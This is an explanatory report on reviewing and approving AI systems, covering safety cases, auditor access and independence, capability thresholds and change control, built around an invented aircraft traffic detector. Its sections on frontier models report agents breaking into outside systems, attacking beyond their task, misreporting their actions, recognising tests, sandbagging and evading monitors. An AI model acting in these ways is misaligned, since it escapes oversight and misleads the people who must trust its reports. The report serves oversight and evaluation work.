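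Recurring weaknesses that reviewers look for include comparisons without a threshold and test results without a standard for their quality. As an example of the first, suppose unaided pilots overlook 1 aircraft in 10. A traffic detector that missed 1 in 20 would support the claim "no worse than a pilot", although its miss rate is fifty times the network's limit of 1 in 1,000. Comparison is sometimes the only option, because many AI tasks have no agreed answers to test against. The safety case should then specify how much better than the baseline the system has to be, and how well the baseline has been measured.

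Lee and colleagues offer templates and reusable patterns for such arguments. A template can remind a developer to state a threshold, but the developer can still choose a poor one, so somebody has to review the completed argument.

### What the reviewer does

The following example applies the procedure to the traffic detector, using invented numbers. A reviewer of a more dangerous product would need larger samples.

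1. **Check independence.** Each reviewer declares past work on the detector, financial interests and any job offer from the developer. The reviewer also asks who collected the test data and whom those people report to.

2. **Sample the records.** The reviewer, not the developer, picks records at random and follows each one from requirement to data, training run and test. By the failure-free formula, if 5% of the records are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer should also look at every record on which a severe hazard depends, because a random sample may miss it.

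3. **Rerun tests on unseen data.** Three hundred new encounters can't confirm a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but they can expose a badly wrong claim. A network exactly at the limit would have only about a 0.4% chance of missing three or more. One that misses 1 in 50 would do so 94% of the time. These figures apply if the new encounters have the same mix of conditions as in service. If the reviewer deliberately chooses hard ones, the results have to be compared condition by condition.

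4. **Seek counter-evidence.** For each claim, the reviewer writes down what would show it to be false, then looks for that. The search should include failed training runs, complaints from test pilots and versions of the network that the developer abandoned. The reviewer lists each defeater as answered, accepted as a remaining risk or still open.

5. **Record dissent.** Panel members write down their verdicts before they discuss them, so that a senior colleague's opinion doesn't settle the matter early. The developer may correct factual errors in the report but has no say in its conclusions. Anyone who still disagrees adds a signed explanation, which goes to the authority with the report.

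6. **Recommend a decision to the authority.** "Go" means that the evidence supports every claim and no safety defeater is open. "No-go" means that an open defeater could make the top claim false. "Conditional go" is for a problem that a restriction can remove from the first flight.

Suppose the developer has no test results above 2,000 metres. The panel could approve the detector for flights between 300 and 2,000 metres and have it switch off higher up. A promise to finish the tests by June would not be an adequate condition for approval above 2,000 metres, because pilots would use the detector there in the meantime.

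### How much access a reviewer needs

The procedure fails if the developer can withhold material. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends input-output access as the minimum for an informative audit. Testing with this access shows how the system behaves, uses the same methods on any type of model, and carries less risk for the developer than deeper access. The two positions are compatible because the minimum for an informative audit may still be too little for a rigorous one.

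| Access | What the reviewer of the traffic detector can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run new encounters and edited pictures | Whether the training data included the test flights |
| Weights | Search systematically for harmful changes to a picture, prove properties, confirm which version is installed | Where the training pictures came from |
| Training data and records | Find leakage, missing gliders, wrong labels and failed runs | Anything that nobody wrote down |
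| Staff | Ask about abandoned designs, deadlines and disagreements | Anything that people don't know or won't disclose |

In the simple weighted sum from the first section, a reviewer with the weights can read off the most harmful change to every pixel at once, while a reviewer who sees only the score would have to change the pixels one at a time, which takes about a million runs. Real networks are more complicated, but weights still let a reviewer search where failures are likely instead of guessing. The auditing game with a deceptive language model is consistent with this, since only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective.

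Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for all such companies. Level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

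These levels describe confidence in an audit, unlike aviation's assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A developer with a good level 1 audit may have a safer product than one with a poor level 2 audit, but outsiders have less reason to believe it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting a few auditors inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if audits become common, but they also know from experience what companies withhold.

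Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, notified bodies can examine the training, validation and test data where relevant, and they can run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They can get the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and they must give reasons for the request. Gate 5 requires access to both the data and the parameters, so a contract for the traffic detector should settle that access before development starts.

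### Confirmation bias and paid auditors

People who set out to show that a product is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their conclusion and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people responsible widely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway, and they missed the fire hazard. An independent adviser also failed to check the work properly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong.

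Listing defeaters is a similar remedy, though its value depends on who makes the list. Luettig and colleagues were frank about the gaps in their argument, but they were university researchers with no product to launch. A company that hopes to sell the traffic detector by December has less reason to be frank. The reviewer should therefore list defeaters independently before reading the developer's list, then count how many the developer left out.

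Auditors are harder to keep independent when the developer chooses and pays them, because an auditor who reports many faults may lose the next contract. The EU AI Act bars notified bodies from designing the systems they assess and from consulting work that could conflict with their independence, but providers can still choose which notified body assesses their system. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

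Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between companies and audit firms, a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides evidence from pollution control that payment matters. It reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories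 reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about a safety case. For AI, the auditing games show that capable teams with good access can find planted faults, but not how often paid auditors find real faults in products a company wants to release.

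The authority overseeing the traffic detector could borrow the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the authority would assign reviewers from an accredited list, and a second team would repeat one review in ten without seeing the first team's report. The authority could also plant a few known faults in the records to measure how many each team finds.

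## Approving general-purpose models

The traffic detector has one job, so a reviewer can trace that job from requirement to test. A large language model can do many jobs. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions, and the same weights can then translate a letter, write a program or summarise a patient's notes. An agent is a large language model, connected to tools such as a web browser, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision.

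### Where the earlier steps fail

| Step | Traffic detector | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Height, daylight, cloud, bank angle | Any text a user can type, and anything the tools return |
| List of functions | Marks aircraft | Developers discover some abilities only after training |
| Data review | A source and a label for every picture | A product maker usually can't inspect the training data |
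| Test against right answers | The aircraft was there or it wasn't | Many tasks have no agreed answer |
| Frozen version | Weights, camera, tone software | Prompts, tools and the supplier's updates also change the behaviour |

The detector's team had 240 pairs of conditions to cover. Covering the inputs of a language model is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and a prompt can run to thousands of words. Formal verification is no easier. Zheng and colleagues point out that it scales badly to such models and that open-ended tasks are hard to specify.

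Tests of single actions can also make an agent look much safer than it is on long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overstepping its instructions with each action, and the actions are independent, it will do so in about 5% of tasks that take 500 actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

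Much of the earlier method applies again once someone states a use for the model. The maker of a medical or aviation product can state the use, and then asks an authority to approve the product with the model as one component. The company that trained the model can't list the uses, because its customers will choose them. It has to decide whether to release the model at all, which requires a different kind of evidence.

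### A language model inside a bounded product

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared software from the company Aidoc that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans. It runs on CARE1, a large model that Aidoc built to support many imaging tasks, but the cleared function is much narrower. The software moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. Each scan either shows a fracture or doesn't, so testers can count missed fractures and false alerts without examining everything else CARE1 might do. CARE1 is an imaging model, but a developer could narrow a language model in the same way.

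Zheng and colleagues recommend a general design in which the model acts as a constrained assistant and never controls the machine directly. Ordinary software checks the model's output against a written contract, which states the conditions the model needs and the form its output must take. The contract also defines the output's meaning, including its units, how long it stays valid, its confidence level and the evidence supporting it. When the model can't determine an answer, it must report "unknown" instead of guessing. As with the F-16's collision system, a monitor can hand control to a simpler, verified function.

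Suppose the traffic detector's maker adds a language model that turns the pilot's speech into commands. The model may return only "mute the tone", "restore the tone", "repeat the last warning" or "not understood". Ordinary software rejects any other output, ends each mute after one minute and allows at most one mute an hour.

These limits hold whatever the model does, but they aren't enough. A model that wrongly muted the tone every hour would silence it for one minute in 60, affecting about 17 encounters per 1,000. Even if the symbol on the display was enough in half of those encounters, the rest would be four times the limit for silent misses.

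The maker could either require the pilot to confirm each mute with a button or measure how often the model mutes the tone by mistake. One wrong mute per 100 flight hours would affect 0.17 encounters per 1,000, which fits within the 0.62 that the safety case leaves for faults other than the network's. To show that rate by the failure-free formula, the maker would need about 300 flight hours without a wrong mute. The result applies to one version of the model with one prompt, so the supplier contract has to prohibit unannounced updates.

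### Capability thresholds as gates

Companies that release general-purpose models have written their own rules for approving them. They test whether a model could cause severe harm and require safeguards if it could. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes.

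Each threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a gate. The company may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are required.

A technology's readiness level rises as its developer shows that it works, and each step brings the product closer to use. Crossing a capability threshold instead delays a model's release until the safeguards are good enough. The threshold depends on what anyone could do with the model, whether or not the developer intends it. In this respect it resembles an aviation assurance level, except that aviation engineers rate the harm from one intended function.

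If a readiness test fails to bring out what a product can do, the product arrives late, but if a capability test fails in the same way, a dangerous model may be released with weak safeguards. Company policies therefore call for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR also found that these policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short.

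### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

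Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Those attacks can't have come from published answers, so they are stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

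OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The case for release rested on tests of those safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also placed decoy targets in difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. With production safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though Astra's result is weaker evidence if OpenAI ran only a few tests.

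Average scores can also overstate how well a safeguard withstands repeated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main safety document for the model, reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.21% of the time, an attacker with 500 attempts would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. For attempts to bypass refusals over several turns, OpenAI does report how the safeguard's success rate falls as the attacker gets more tries.

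Several outside groups examined Astra. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, ran trials with hidden instructions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks outside its task, even when the task's limits were explicit.

AISI's result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably acts as people intend. The decoy test and AISI's test involved different situations, so both results can be correct. But OpenAI based its decoys on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test, so good behaviour in the decoy test is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody has encountered.

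OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to explain which tests it built after training and how the decoy test related to training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra meets the Critical threshold but disputes several conclusions about the model's alignment. It suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

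An outside check is also worth less if the developer changes the product afterwards, as happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that its own testers had confirmed the launch version's defences against serious cyber misuse, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. An aircraft reviewer would insist on testing the installed version.

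### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, within a month. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, continued without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

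OpenAI treated the new model's poor behavior as sufficient reason not to ship it, and did not let gains elsewhere make up for it. The decision was not caused by a capability threshold. The public evidence is thin, mainly the company's description of its own tests. The reported faults are somewhat more credible, though, because a company has little reason to invent faults in a product it hoped to sell. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

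Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card in the same month. Like Astra's, the card is the developer's account of its own product, so a reviewer should ask which results an outside body has reproduced on the released version. In a post, thezvi wrote that Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead, and urged the company to use that lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

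### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a camera network, a language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, and may behave better when it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

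A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of ordinary tasks, recognises a share q of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then show a failure rate of:

(1 − q) × p

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, testers will see 1 failure in 1,000 tests. At that recognition rate, showing with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 would take about 29,950 tests without a failure instead of 2,995, because only the tests the model doesn't recognise count as evidence. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can establish that limit.

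Nobody can measure q directly. OpenAI counts cases in which Astra reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and calls these "verbalized metagaming". It uses "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning and undermines the meaning of the result. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing, so these counts can only give a lower bound. One way to look beyond what a model writes is to suppress internal features linked to test recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

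### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can check it for signs of trouble, but the reasoning may be incomplete or may not reflect the process that produced the answer. The same problem arises when a pilot's display shows a box around an aircraft but the network responded to the aircraft's trail.

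OpenAI reports in *Safety overview* (2026) that this evidence became weaker with Astra. Compared with Sol, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests unnoticed, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, but concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

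These results show what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would do so on its own. A safety case can still use the monitors because an alarm is evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for Sol. The developer should support its claim about the monitors with a detection rate measured on planted misbehaviour, just as planted faults were used for the traffic detector's reviewers, and should measure the rate again for every new model.

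### Safety cases before training continues

An agent can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by rewards) run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

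The guidelines described in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover training but not internal or external deployment. Under them, developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and set limits on test recognition that block further work if exceeded. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. Other measures include stronger isolation, records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and alerts that pause a run automatically.

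Some of the procedure resembles the review of the traffic detector. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a dissent report in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI publishes its findings after serious incidents.

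Everyone who holds those vetoes works for the company. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. Thezvi objects that a list of known risks leaves out unknown ones, and argues that an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

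Researchers had worked on safety cases for some years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. One argument that Lee and colleagues found in the literature is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. Goemans and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, wrote a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks. The developer turns each feared attack into test tasks, shows that the model fails them despite serious efforts to help it succeed, and argues that the real attack is harder than the tasks.

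A developer can't use this argument for a model like Astra that has crossed the threshold. The case must then rest on safeguards and on how the model behaves. A model's ability to recognize tests and weaker monitoring weaken this kind of case most. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts from the older definition of a safety case, which covers a system only in a given context. For a general-purpose model, the developer must create that context by restricting who may use the model, with which tools and under what supervision.

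OpenAI has since applied gates to the whole path to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. In later stages, it relies more on the model's own behaviour.

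IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company can also stop research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, 1,000 agents each acting once a second could still take 35,000 actions, so the isolation has to hold until the workloads stop. The same article reports an 11-day halt in September after an agent in training gained limited internet access.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

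AI companies write their own thresholds and can revise them, whereas an aircraft maker can't change the definition of level A when its product turns out to require that level. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and chose to handle it through other policies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August 2026, shortly after it warned that Astra might be Critical.

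Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but the gate now depends on what competitors do, which has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

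Revising a threshold can be justified, because the first one may be wrong, just as one of the requirements for ACAS Xu turned out to be at fault rather than the networks. A reviewer can check when the company made the change. A company that changes a threshold before testing a model, and publishes its reasons, has a better claim to good faith than one that changes it after seeing the result.

Commercial pressure also affects how companies apply their rules. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes such reports seriously, has slowed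 some development and needs to improve its security faster.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals would discourage staff from raising concerns and working with outside experts. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising concerns. It was then still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

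The pauses show that a company's own gates can constrain it and put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI uses that disadvantage to argue for common standards. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each limit (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

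To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually follow, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction, but it also depends on how a model splits text into pieces, which varies between companies. If two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1/16, the one that splits it into two pieces has a perplexity of 4 and the one that splits it into four has a perplexity of 2. A common standard would have to correct for this, for example by measuring per character.

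According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until an outside body can measure a model and refuse its release, the developer both seeks approval and grants it.

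## Changes after approval

An approval covers one version of a product, for one use, under one set of conditions. For the traffic detector, the version includes the camera, flight computer and tone software as well as the weights. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

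Learned components fit this approach badly because developers want to retrain them on data collected in service. An approval can also lose its basis even if no file on the aeroplane changes.

| What changes | Example for the traffic detector | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The team retrains the network on new pictures | Every test of the old weights |
| The sensor | The supplier replaces the camera with a sharper one | Tests with the old camera's pictures |
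| A software library | A new version rounds differently when it resizes pictures | The comparison of the training and flight computers |
| The inputs | Air taxis with eight rotors become common | The claim that the test encounters resemble those in service |
| The users | Flying schools buy the detector for their students | The assumption that pilots spot nine in ten missed aircraft |
| What people know | A pilot discovers that a scratched lens hides aircraft | The claim that the list of operating conditions is complete |

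New knowledge can also come from attackers. EASA warns that a learned component's protection against attack may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because no protective measure has proved effective in all cases.

Developers can record such dependencies in advance. An example card from Lavin and colleagues, for software that examines brain tissue, assumes that the images in training and in use come from exactly the same sensors and warns that a new source will require retraining. Reviewers also worried that users would change the inputs by sending the software mainly the slides they found difficult. Similarly, pilots who trust the traffic detector may start flying in thicker haze.

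### Deciding which evidence survives

The following procedure is a compromise between repeating every check after a change, which is slow, and repeating only those that seem relevant, which is risky.

1. Write down every difference from the approved version, use and conditions, including side effects such as an updated library.
2. For each piece of evidence, list what it depends on, such as the weights, camera, software, operating conditions or users.
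3. Keep the evidence if nothing on its list has changed. Otherwise, treat it as invalid unless the team can show that the change doesn't affect it.
4. Trace each invalid result to the claims it supports, and reopen those claims.
5. Repeat the necessary tests, and compare the new version with the approved one in each condition.
6. Ask an independent reviewer to check the lists from step 2, because a missing dependency can leave invalid evidence in the safety case.

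Suppose the team retrains the traffic detector's network on the old daytime pictures and new night ones. At night, another aircraft may appear as a few points of light with no visible shape. The team might want to use the new weights only by day, or it might also want to remove the daylight limit.

| Evidence | New weights, daytime only | New weights, night flight allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture sources and labels | Daytime records stand, but the night pictures need their own | The same, plus a check that the pictures cover night conditions |
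| Test of 2,995 encounters without a miss | Repeat for the new weights | Repeat, and add at least 2,995 night encounters |
| Tests with edited trails | Repeat | Repeat, and add tests with lights on the ground |
| Monitor catches 29 of 29 misses | Repeat, because the new network may miss different aircraft | Redesign the monitor, which treats darkness as outside the limits, and test it |
| Proof that each mark leads to a tone within half a second | Stands | Stands |
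| Simulator trials with pilots | Stand, unless false alarms have become more common | Repeat in darkness |
| Safety assessment | Update with the new test results | Redo for night flight |

If a detector is retrained to recognise lights in the dark, its daytime test has to be repeated, even if it never flies at night. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the retraining can also change how the network responds to a glider in daylight.

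If the team kept the recordings of the old test flights out of the retraining and tuning, it can run the new network on them without flying again.

### Why an unchanged average is not enough

Suppose the old and new networks each miss 9 of the same 10,000 daytime encounters, just within the limit of 10.

| Encounters | Number | Missed by the old network | Missed by the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
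| Sun behind the other aircraft | 400 | 8 | 2 |
| Gliders away from the sun | 100 | 0 | 7 |
| All others | 9,500 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9** | **9** |

The new network performs better near the sun but misses 7% of gliders, seventy times the overall limit. An owner who flies near a gliding club would be worse off after the update.

The increase for gliders is unlikely to be chance. If the new network were no worse on gliders, each changed result would be as likely to be an improvement as a new miss, and the probability of seven new misses and no improvements would be 1 in 2⁷, or about 0.8%. But if the team searched 24 groups, the probability of finding such a pattern by chance in at least one of them could be as high as 19%. The team should name the important groups before the test, or confirm a surprising result with new encounters.

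*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in patients without it. The developers used a locked test set and did not split any patient's data between sets. They also had to confirm that results for patient subgroups were not worse than the previous version's by more than an accepted margin.

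Comparing each update only with the previous version would not be enough. If each update could be up to 10% worse than the last, a network that started with 4 misses in 10,000 encounters could reach 10.4 after ten updates, which exceeds the limit even though every update passed its comparison.

### Three rules for approving changes

The simplest rule is MLTRL's, under which any change to a component in service returns it to Level 7 or earlier. Nobody has to argue about whether a change is important, but correcting a spelling on the display sends the component back at least to Level 7, just as replacing the network does.

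The FDA lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out its three parts, which the current version, dated August 2025, keeps:

- **The description of modifications** lists specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will install them.
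- **The modification protocol** says how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A plan might cover retraining on more data of the same kind, a new make of scanner, or better performance for a group of patients within the approved population. It can't change the device's intended use.

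If a retrained model fails its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and so do most changes to the plan itself. The FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices, if a manufacturer departs from its plan. It does not intend to review again the adequacy of changes made under the plan, so it has to judge the manufacturer's method before the results are available.

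Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

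*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how precisely a provider has to describe planned changes. The Act's test also doesn't correspond directly to any concept in EU medical device law, so a manufacturer has to consider both laws. Manufacturers have little practice to learn from because the high-risk duties were postponed and have not yet started.

Neither set of rules directly governs the traffic detector, but suppose each did:

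| Change | MLTRL | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library update with identical outputs | Level 7 or earlier | Probably no submission | Probably no new assessment |
| Retraining on more daytime pictures | Level 7 or earlier | No submission if the plan covers it and the network passes | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| New make of camera | Level 7 or earlier | The same | The same |
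| Use at night | Level 7 or earlier, though earlier makes more sense | Probably a new submission | New assessment, because the conditions of use are part of the intended purpose |

Under the AI Act, the provider is the first to judge whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and it has a financial reason to decide that it doesn't. The FDA's list reduces this risk because the manufacturer and the agency settle most disagreements before the manufacturer has an update to sell.

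### Few medical devices have change plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had change plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans publicly listed the planned changes, 83% reported a protocol and 72% reported an impact assessment. Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers have not been identified. Timing may partly explain the low use, because the FDA didn't finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024.

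Use of predetermined change control plans has since grown in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans in data up to April 2026, and the FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how far performance could fall before the manufacturer had to retrain the model. The confidential plans may contain these details, but hospitals can't check them.

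### When accuracy falls without a change to the model

Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answers. Nirujan and colleagues note that accuracy can fall while standard measures such as processor and memory use look normal.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were higher than official figures in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and more than double them in early 2013. Changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. It had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could increase flu-related searches even if no more people were ill.

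Researchers found the error because health authorities published independent figures. The traffic detector's developer therefore has to keep collecting an independent record of traffic after shadow operation ends.

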